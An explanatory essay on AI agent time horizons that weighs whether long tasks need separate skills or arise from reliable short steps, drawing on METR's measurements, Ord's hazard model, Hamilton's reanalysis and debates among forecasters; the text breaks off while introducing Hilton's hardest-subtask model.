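# Do long tasks need skills of their own? Evidence that would decide the question for AI agents

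## What a time horizon measures and what the two hypotheses say

An AI agent is a language model that works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a control loop. The agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it submits an answer. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) why an agent that can do an 8-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, when 16 hours of work is just 8 hours of work done twice.

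A longer job may need skills that a shorter one does not, such as planning, dividing up the time, and remembering in hour 14 what was decided in hour 3. Or it may need no new skills and simply offer more chances to fail. Ord gave the second explanation in 2025. He assumed a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. He has since accepted that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. If long tasks need their own skills, agents could become nearly flawless at short tasks and still stall on long projects. If they don't, getting better at short tasks should also make agents better at long ones, without anyone aiming for that.

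### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours in Ord's puzzle are the time tasks take people, and they come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes about 9 minutes. One of the longest tasks, at 8 hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

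Task length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Where METR had no usable human time, it fell back on an estimate. The agents then attempt each task several times, and a scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. To turn these marks into a single number per agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

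Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope. The difference of logarithms is the number of doublings between the horizon and the task length. The slope is how much the agent's log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall with each doubling of task length.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The same calculation gives the chance of success for any other task length.

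| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | +1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | +0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

For the 80% horizon one reads the curve the other way. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, and at 0.6 per doubling that puts the task 2.3 doublings below the horizon. Two hours halved 2.3 times is about 24 minutes. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the general rule for a success rate *p* as

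$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the slope per unit of natural logarithm, here 0.6/0.693 or about 0.87. The gap of a factor of five is typical of real agents: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. At 99% the example gives about 36 seconds, but METR does not report horizons at that level, because an accurate estimate would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

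This agent completes some 16-hour tasks and fails some half-hour ones. Its 2-hour horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the 50% threshold is a convention. So part of Ord's puzzle comes from people talking about horizons as if an agent could do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The slope, or how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, still needs to be explained.

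A time horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do.

An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs (the number METR now uses) would all have the same result on only about 3% of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports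 the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, with the success probabilities given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are.

This does not fit well with the simplest version of the "more chances to go wrong" explanation, in which errors occur at random and at the same rate everywhere. Some tasks evidently require something that a given agent cannot do, while others of the same length do not. But we cannot tell from success rates alone whether the agent lacks a skill specific to long projects or something more ordinary, such as a fact about a programming library.

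Differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length also affect the horizon estimates. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a model that allows for these differences and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The 50% horizon is safer to argue from.

### Length and difficulty rise together

METR requires each task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so Ord's "8 hours done twice" does not describe its long tasks. Under this rule, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

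The rule is sensible, since many agents could do separable work in parallel and we would learn little about long tasks from it. But it makes the decline in success harder to explain. The long tasks in METR's suite have more steps than the short ones, and their later steps also depend more on earlier ones. Either difference could be causing the agent to fail.

Longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said the team wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He called that intuition "mushy", and one of his own examples of a hard task fits it poorly. That task is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Solving it requires knowing which published attacks apply and how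 to adapt them, so it is hard more because of the expertise it requires than the number of actions. An agent could therefore fail it without being bad at long projects.

Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself and whether an early mistake is likely to do permanent damage. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so agents that fail on long tasks in this suite might fail on short, messy ones as well. The suite has very few short tasks with high messiness scores on which to check this.

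The time a task takes also depends on which human does it. When METR tested issues from one of its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. The contractor presumably spent much of the extra 76 minutes getting to know unfamiliar code, which makes a task longer but is a different difficulty from planning a long project.

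Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems by estimating the shape of the relation from the data. Each doubling added roughly the same amount over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A 5-hour task in this suite, by contrast, is much harder for an AI than a 30-minute one. Fixed overhead may partly explain the flat stretch. In a small set of recordings, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit.

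Nguyen and Fithian add that nothing guarantees the same relation will hold for tasks longer than those METR has now. If success dropped suddenly beyond, say, 40 hours, the cause could be harder steps in the new tasks just as well as the lack of a long-task skill.

### The two hypotheses

Under the *separate-skill hypothesis*, long tasks require abilities that short tasks hardly test and that can lag behind short-task ability. The abilities usually proposed are planning, managing time and keeping track of a project. Under the *emergent-competence hypothesis*, ordinary error repair and accuracy on short steps are enough for success on long tasks.

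Both hypotheses predict that success falls with task length, so the downward slope in METR's data doesn't favor either. They disagree about whether an agent's success on the parts of a task accounts for its success on the whole. Suppose an 8-hour task has four stages, and an agent that starts each stage from a correct state completes it 80% of the time. If the stages are independent and all four must succeed, the agent should complete the whole task about 41% of the time, or somewhat more if it can repair earlier mistakes in later stages. A result near 41% would count against the separate-skill hypothesis, at least for that task and that agent. Suppose instead that the agent completes the whole task only 15% of the time, that the shortfall recurs across many tasks, and that it is largest where the work needs the most planning. The emergent-competence hypothesis would then be hard to defend.

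In this comparison, the experimenter does the work of dividing up the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes a related point against the idea that automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy. Splitting big tasks into small ones makes the pieces depend on context they do not contain, and makes it hard to work out which piece was responsible for a good or bad result (the credit assignment problem). On the separate-skill hypothesis, agents lack the skill of handling these dependencies. A defender of emergent competence can accept that the dependencies exist but argue that an agent handles them with the same reading and reasoning it uses on a ten-minute job.

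The separate-skill hypothesis needs the clause about lagging behind because both sides can accept that long projects involve planning. If planning ability always rose in step with short-task ability, one could predict long-task success from short-task scores alone, and the hypothesis would not change any forecast.

The emergent-competence hypothesis also has a weakness, because "accuracy on short steps" may depend on how many steps came before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of how well language models carry out many steps in a row, found that accuracy per step falls as the steps accumulate, partly because models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own errors. An agent may therefore be less accurate in the fifth hour of a task than in the first minute. Such a decline would refute a strict version of the hypothesis, which holds that short-task accuracy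 carries over unchanged to long tasks, but it would not show that the agent lacks a skill such as planning.

### The disputed border

Much of the disagreement could be about words. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Someone who believes in separate skills can count adaptation to mistakes as one of them, while someone who believes in emergent competence can call it ordinary error repair, which the definition already includes. They would be describing the same agent and expecting the same things of it. Planning can be classified either way too, since even a five-minute task needs a little.

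The dispute is meaningful only if researchers can measure the supposed skill separately from short-task ability. For error recovery, an experimenter could plant a mistake in a ten-minute task and see whether the agent finds and fixes it. If scores on such tests predict how well agents recover during long projects, recovery is part of short-task ability. If two agents recover equally well in short tests but one of them regularly fails to trace a fault back to a decision it made hours earlier, long tasks require something the short tests missed. METR's debugging example falls between these cases, because the agent has to repair errors and also remember a long history of attempts.

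### Too few long tasks in training

A third possibility is that agents are bad at long tasks because they have had little training on them. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed computing budget covers more of them. The post calls this a causal-historical explanation and distinguishes it from mechanistic ones, which describe what makes the finished model fail at a long task.

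Scarcity of training on long tasks is compatible with both hypotheses, because it explains where the deficit came from, not what it consists of. Models that rarely saw long projects may never have learned to plan them, as the separate-skill hypothesis holds. Or they may plan well enough but have had little practice at keeping their steps accurate late in a long task, or at repairing a mistake once it has spread, which fits emergent competence. If developers add long tasks to the training mix and agents then get better at long tasks, the result supports the scarcity explanation. Researchers would also have to test the agents on the individual steps to learn whether they gained a new skill or just became more dependable at those steps.

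## The case that long tasks need skills of their own

A programmer can write a simple function in five minutes without much of a plan. To get the best score in an eight-hour machine learning experiment, the programmer has to choose which ideas to try, how long to work on each one and when to stop. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* draws this contrast, which is a good starting point for the separate-skill hypothesis because someone could write a hundred simple functions without ever facing the decisions the experiment depends on.

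### Skills that a five-minute task barely uses

Before starting a long project, someone has to divide it into parts. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising capital or hiring employees. A five-minute task has one or two parts, and the instructions usually name them. The parts of a long project depend on each other, and people may not notice a bad division until they try to fit the parts together.

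A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted that this is much of an obstacle. The reader argued that if an agent can do 8-hour tasks, an orchestrating program could split a project of any length into 8-hour pieces, and the horizon for well-specified tasks would rise sharply. That works if the project is easy to split. METR excludes tasks that are trivial to split, so splitting its long tasks is part of the work.

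Long tasks also require an agent to ration time and compute. An agent with eight hours and one graphics processor must decide whether a three-hour training run is worth it, a decision that doesn't arise in a five-minute task. According to *5 hypotheses*, models have trouble telling how much clock time their own work takes, which would make rationing well difficult even for a model that understood the trade-off.

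The same post reports that models often persist with a failing approach instead of switching. On a short task, the agent loses a few minutes and can start again. Five hours into a long task, it has to decide whether an untried alternative is worth throwing away work for. It may also fail to notice that it is stuck. The AI Futures Project describes an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Claude wandered for hours through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often seemed to forget where it was, and repeated things it had already done.

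Long tasks can require an agent to keep track of information it would otherwise forget. During a five-minute task, everything the agent has done fits in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. A long project can outgrow the window, and then the agent has to decide what to write down and what to drop. One reader of *5 hypotheses* suggested that developers train models on tasks that fit in one window, so models don't need to learn habits such as taking notes.

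The remaining candidate is judging quality where no test exists. A test can check whether a ten-line function gives the right output. An 8-hour task tends to involve design choices, and a month-long one may call for code that other people can maintain, which no automatic test measures well. In 2025, agents relied heavily on tests. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks with a scoring function that the worker can call at any time. Agents called it about 25 to 37 times an hour, and human experts called it 3.4 times an hour. Lifland expected that agents able to do long tasks with good feedback would soon manage with less of it, since the sub-tasks of a long project already demand some judgment. He estimated that this would take about six months' worth of extra progress, while two professional forecasters estimated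 about eighteen months' worth.

Judgment, however, is the skill least tied to task length. An experimenter could show a model two designs and ask which will be easier to maintain, a question that would take ten minutes to answer. If models do badly, they lack a skill, but short tests can reveal it.

The hypothesis matters only if these skills can also lag behind short-task ability. Work trials offer some evidence that they do. Companies often hire people for years after a week's trial, and this seems to work because people who do well for a week usually do well for months. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that AI systems can pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. The jobs' length could explain this gap. But trial tasks are also tidier than real work (the post says the same of METR's day-long tasks), so that could explain it too.

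### Five explanations, sorted

*5 hypotheses* offers five explanations of why models fail on long tasks, based largely on its author's experience at METR. Not all of them support the separate-skill hypothesis.

| Explanation | What goes wrong on a long task | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment or taste | Success depends on choices that are hard to define and score | Separate skill, if short tests miss it |
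| Narrow expertise | The task needs specialist know-how that the model lacks | Neither |
| Random failures | More steps give more chances to slip | Emergent competence |
| Distribution shift and self-conditioning | The model is far from the conditions of its training, or its own errors lead to more errors | Mostly emergent competence |
| Time and resource management | The agent spends its hours and computing power badly | Separate skill |

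If models fail long tasks because they lack narrow expertise, that supports neither hypothesis, because a short exam on the same subject would expose the gap. The post's author thinks this is unlikely to explain failures on METR's tasks, since models seem to know the relevant fields well, but that it might explain their failures in work more generally. The author thinks random failures are "definitely part of the explanation", but the simple version of that explanation can't account for why one model has different time horizons in different domains.

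Distribution shift, like the shortage of long training tasks, fits both hypotheses. A 16-hour task can run to tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), probably far more than the tasks in a model's training. The model could make mistakes more often on familiar steps, or it could be unable to plan at that length.

The author wrote the post quickly, ran no experiment to separate the five explanations, and asks for work that would. The author thinks one of them, time and resource management, has been neglected. It is also the explanation that best fits the hypothesis that long tasks need separate skills.

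### Kokotajlo's argument from the limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a more general argument in response to METR's 2025 paper. If an AI system can do tasks below some length but not above it, there must be a reason, which he takes to be that the system lacks a skill that isn't important for the shorter tasks but tends to be crucial for the longer ones. The argument doesn't depend on knowing what the skill is.

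Kokotajlo then argues that humans have only a finite number of skills that AI systems lack. He expects most of these skills to start to matter on short tasks, with few new ones needed as tasks get longer and none beyond around a few years. Moving from six-minute to one-hour tasks would therefore require many new skills, but moving from one-day to ten-day tasks would require few. If AI systems learn skills at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in the length of task they can do should take less time than the one before.

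To use invented numbers, suppose that going from 6-minute tasks to 1-hour tasks takes 40 new skills, going from 1 hour to 10 hours takes 20, and going from 10 hours to 100 takes 10. A field that adds 20 skills a year would need two years for the first step, one year for the second and six months for the third.

Other participants in the discussion questioned both halves of this. One argued that skills come in degrees, so AI systems might have every relevant skill at 50% of the human level and improve to 60% and then 70% without ever gaining a new one. Kokotajlo agreed that skills come in degrees but didn't think this changed the analysis much. Another participant asked why learning should proceed at a steady rate when examples of high-level skills may be far scarcer in the training data.

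A defender of emergent competence would object to an earlier step in the argument, the inference that a limit on task length shows a missing skill. An agent that has every skill it needs but occasionally makes a small error will also do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* illustrates this with a video game. Playing a large number of levels instead of a couple may require no new ability, but it gives the agent many more chances to make an error that it never repairs. Other long tasks are hard because the path to the solution is difficult to see. Kokotajlo's inference holds when an agent fails because it can't see that path, but not when it fails because of an occasional unrepaired error. METR's horizon doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

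### The meta-skill argument

The AI Futures Project argues that the missing abilities are general ones: memory, organisation, planning and meta-learning (getting better at learning itself). People succeed at long projects, it says, because these abilities let them treat a big project as a set of smaller goals. On this account, Zuckerberg had ordinary skills, such as coding and pitching to investors, and *meta-skills* (learning new skills, combining them, and working out which one to use), but no special skill for twenty-year projects. When a plan went wrong, he stopped and reassessed.

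If that is right, an agent that acquires the meta-skills should be able to handle projects of almost any length. The group expects that going from a horizon of one second to one day requires more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years. Both are increases by a factor of roughly 100,000, or between 16 and 17 doublings, so they would take about equally long if the doubling time were constant. On the meta-skill argument, the second should go much faster, which would make growth superexponential (each doubling takes less time than the one before). *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* mentions a variant in which agents soon acquire a meta-skill such as long-term planning and suddenly become able to do long tasks.

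In support, the group notes that people usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, whereas the scores of AI systems level off. It attributes the difference to practice. People pursue long goals from childhood on, and over hundreds of millions of years, evolution shaped their ancestors to do the same, while developers train models mostly on very short tasks.

This evidence is about people. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for humans, the step from 1-month to 2-month tasks is easier than the step from 1-day to 2-day tasks, but they called it unclear whether the same would hold for AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. Even so, they gave superexponential growth a probability of 40 to 45%.

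### Hilton's objection

In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton, who works on AI safety at the research group ARC, is unconvinced that any meta-skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. He compares one project of ten million human-years with ten projects of a million human-years each. He finds it plausible that the single project is meaningfully harder, because someone has to combine ten highly intricate results into one. If so, every tenfold increase in length brings a new difficulty, however long the projects already are.

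Hilton also applies the meta-skill argument to chess, where Elo ratings measure playing strength and the best humans reach about 2800. Tactical ability looks like a meta-skill of chess, so by the AI Futures Project's reasoning, a program that had mastered it should need fewer new skills to climb from 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. Hilton says this has not happened. At the very least, he adds, anyone who wants to give the argument much weight should spell it out more carefully.

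Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that the chess comparison uses the wrong part of the rating scale. A rating of 3400 is far beyond any human and may be close to the limit of how well anyone can play. He thinks an AI that can do tasks that take top humans a million years is already at about top human level. Moving up to ten-million-year tasks would be like going from a rating of 2799.99 to 2799.991, while moving from 1-hour to 10-hour tasks would be more like gaining 100 points. When he programs, a 10-hour task often needs much more high-level planning, hunting for subtle bugs and steady error correction than a 1-hour task. He can't think of anything new that a ten-million-year task would need if he could already make steady progress for a million years. He conceded that he was mostly restating his intuitions.

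The discussion then raised the argument that success would keep falling with task length even after a system had every meta-skill. A system that completes million-year tasks 99% of the time should complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), and an average ten-million-year task is presumably harder than ten separate million-year tasks. Lifland called this his main reason to doubt that horizons become infinite at some finite date. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that horizon growth speeds up for a while.

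Nobody has observed a million-year project, so neither side can check its intuition about one. On projects of weeks to years, Hilton's point about combining results seems stronger, since merging ten month-long pieces of software is a substantial job in itself. People also rarely do months of software work alone or without outside feedback, as *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* observes, so it is not obvious that any individual has a separate skill for long tasks.

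Hilton has since reopened the question, and in a later post he explains his doubts. He argues that doubling the work an AI must do before it gets one unit of feedback should take about twice the training inputs, such as computing power. Those inputs have grown exponentially. If a task's length for the AI, measured this way, roughly matches its length for humans, time horizons should grow exponentially too. He calls this matching assumption speculative, and recent progress in mathematics seems to count against it.

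Hilton quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, on how quickly models learned to solve harder math problems. The time a mathematician would need for the problems grew roughly tenfold a year, from five seconds for school problems to about 100 minutes for olympiad problems. On that trend, Brown did not expect a model to solve anything like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems, in 2026, and he says it happened much faster than he expected. Hilton writes that if a careful study confirmed the acceleration, it would be substantial evidence against his argument. The study would have to account for the computing power spent on each problem and for the tendency of announced solutions to come from problems that happen to suit AI.

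Confirmation would weaken Hilton's case for exponential growth more than it would strengthen the case for meta-skills. Models might simply be good at the things that take mathematicians a long time. Proofs are also either right or wrong, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that models can judge quality where no test exists.

### How the same hypothesis predicts a stall

The AI Futures Project expects agents to pick up the missing skills. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, agrees that something is missing but expects it to stay that way. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he called the problem "staying on-track across large inferential distances". He argues that a model starts a project with familiar templates, but the project's state becomes increasingly complicated to describe in terms of them as the work goes on. The model still has to keep a clear picture of that state.

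Both men think this ability, which Kokotajlo calls general-purpose long-horizon agency, is the key one for AI systems to develop. Kokotajlo thought that models had probably been improving at it for some years, and that training on many diverse tasks would produce general skills. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only enough for a fixed horizon. He had once expected reasoning models to learn a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time. Instead, OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend how far they could reason. He predicted the same pattern for agents, with each extension requiring a steep increase in computing power.

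Another participant separated long tasks by whether a newcomer could take them over. On some projects, a smart generalist could replace the person doing the work after a short talk and a look at their notes. This participant expected future models to manage such tasks, but to struggle where the work depends on many interlocking ideas that exist only inside the project. People absorb such material more slowly than models in the first minutes, but they keep learning it for months. Ruthenis answered that an agent doesn't know in advance which kind of task it has, and that deciding what to keep and what to discard at each step is difficult. If the distinction is right, a task's length is partly a proxy for how much project-specific knowledge builds up.

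*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares a language model to an office worker with amnesia, who knows a great deal but can't learn anything new. The worker could follow written instructions for simple tasks, but even data entry has common errors and odd cases. An ordinary employee learns to spot these, while the amnesic worker would encounter them as new each day. People also rely on memory of specific events to organise large tasks, because they need to know which sub-tasks are complete and which others depend on them. The post suggests that METR's tasks may happen not to need much memory, in which case time horizons measured on them would overstate what agents can do on long projects in general.

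The post describes several ways to supply memory from outside the model, such as summarising the state of the task or retrieving stored notes. It says no breakthrough is needed and does not conclude that progress will stall. If these methods work, the problem was a lack of tools, and it could disappear quickly. But agents that still record the wrong things when given good storage lack a skill.

Kokotajlo also takes the possibility of a stall seriously. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he singles out two especially plausible causes, which are current AI's limited ability to learn continuously on the job and to learn from few examples. He suggests that a developer could work around the first by updating the model regularly while agents keep large collections of files, and around the second by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents.

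### A toy model of a missing skill

One hypothesis can lead to both forecasts. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a day's ordinary steps, and that tasks longer than one working day also require a skill, such as replanning, which the agent applies successfully only 20% of the time. For a task just over a day long, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%.

| Task length | Ordinary steps only | With the extra skill needed beyond one day |
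|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 95% | 95% |
| One day | 90% | 90% |
| Just over one day | 90% | 18% |
| Two days | 81% | 16% |
| Four days | 66% | 13% |

Compounding alone produces the smooth decline in the middle column and a 50% horizon of about 6.6 days. The missing skill causes a sharp drop, or kink, and keeps the horizon at one day.

Now let the developers improve the ordinary steps until the agent gets through a day of them 99% of the time. Success just beyond one day rises only from 18% to about 20%, and the horizon stays where it was. This is the stall. For tasks longer than a day, the chance of success is

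$$P(d) = s \, r^{d}$$

where *d* is the length in days, *r* is the chance of getting through one day's ordinary steps, and *s* is the chance of applying the extra skill successfully. Setting this to 50% gives the horizon:

$$h = \frac{\ln(0.5/s)}{\ln r}$$

If *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while *r* is 0.99, the horizon goes from 1 day to about 58 days. If *r* were still 0.9, it would reach only about 5.6 days. So improvements in ordinary steps can have almost no effect on the horizon during a stall, then lengthen it all at once when agents gain the skill. Ruthenis and the AI Futures Project disagree, in effect, about how soon *s* will rise.

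A kink like this would be good evidence for the separate-skill hypothesis if the tasks on either side of it were otherwise similar. But it could be hard to see, because METR fits a smooth curve to its data, which would blur a sudden drop. The drop may also come at different lengths for different projects, since some may need replanning after three hours and others after three days. Kokotajlo's long tail of skills, each starting to matter at a different length, could also produce a gradual decline. A smooth curve is therefore evidence only against versions of the hypothesis in which one or two skills become necessary at nearly the same length for every task.

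## The case that long-task success follows from reliable short steps

As in the toy model of a missing skill, ordinary errors alone can make success decline smoothly with task length. Suppose an agent performs each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. If errors on different steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent gets through *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. Setting that equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the horizon, counted in steps:

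$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives this formula by assuming that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. At 99% accuracy, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
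|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | 35% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 99.9% | 95% |

When step accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the horizon therefore has no upper limit, even though step accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

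A small gain on short steps can therefore look like a new ability. If a model has 99% step accuracy and its successor has 99.9%, the score on a 10-step test rises from 90% to 99%, which looks like minor progress on a nearly solved benchmark. On a 500-step test, the score rises from under 1% to 61%. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the new model had learned to manage long projects. By the same formula, doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. A jump in long-task success is thus poor evidence of a new skill unless someone has also measured step accuracy.

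### Adding error repair

Agents do fix some of their mistakes. Let *e* be the error rate per step and *r* the share of errors the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. Only the unrepaired errors ruin the task, so the horizon becomes

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{e\,(1-r)}$$

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors, one step in a thousand contains a fatal error. Its 50% horizon is again about 693 steps, the same as for an agent that errs a tenth as often and repairs nothing.

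Repairing a fraction *r* of its errors multiplies an agent's horizon by about 1/(1 − *r*). Raising the repair rate from 0 to 5% lengthens the horizon by only about 5%, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it. So when an agent already repairs most of its errors, an improvement of a few percentage points can also produce what looks like a leap on long tasks.

The formula leaves out the steps needed to repair errors, but including them hardly changes the result. In a 693-step task, this agent would make about seven errors, and if each took ten extra steps to fix, the work would grow by about a tenth. The assumption of constant accuracy is more doubtful, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself found that accuracy per step falls during a run.

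### Ord's constant hazard model

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, so Ord worked with minutes of human time. The constant chance of failure he assumed is a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far). The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, and Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life gets through each minute's worth of work about 98.9% of the time.

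This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, but it doesn't require defining the steps. Ord notes that the predicted chance of success is the same whether an hour-long task is treated as six 10-minute tasks or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

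Ord fitted such curves to METR's success rates for six agents. They matched the results better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two about equally good overall. He preferred his curves because they need one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to 0.322, given the noise, but he called the evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

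He concluded that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The last conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors at every stage also has a constant hazard rate, just a lower one, so its success rate declines along the same kind of curve with a longer half-life.

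Human performance fitted the constant-hazard model less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard predicts that they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's concession

In a blog post of January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive, gives the chance of success as

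$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes with task length. The hazard is proportional to *t* to the power *k* − 1. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

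Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He didn't think the better fit was decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. On this account, agents do better than his own model had implied on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

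Ord puts the models' typical shape at about 0.6, with little change as models improved. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton's range for the best models is 0.6 to 0.9. Ord was describing all the models and Hamilton only the strongest, which may partly explain the difference. The difference matters most for work that must be reliable. An agent with a 2-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about a minute if its shape were 0.9, and about 6 seconds if it were 0.6. At 0.9 the agent would also be closer to Ord's original model than to the human figure.

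Ord was quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5's shape parameter would be close to the human value, because the model had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one. Instead, its estimated shape parameter was close to those of the other agents, and its scale parameter was close to the human one. He tentatively attributed this to noise in the data for individual models.

### Hilton's hardest subtask

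Both of these models treat a long task as more steps of the same kind. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton observed that a longer task is also more likely to contain one particularly hard part, and he made the simplifying assumption that a task is as hard as its hardest subtask.

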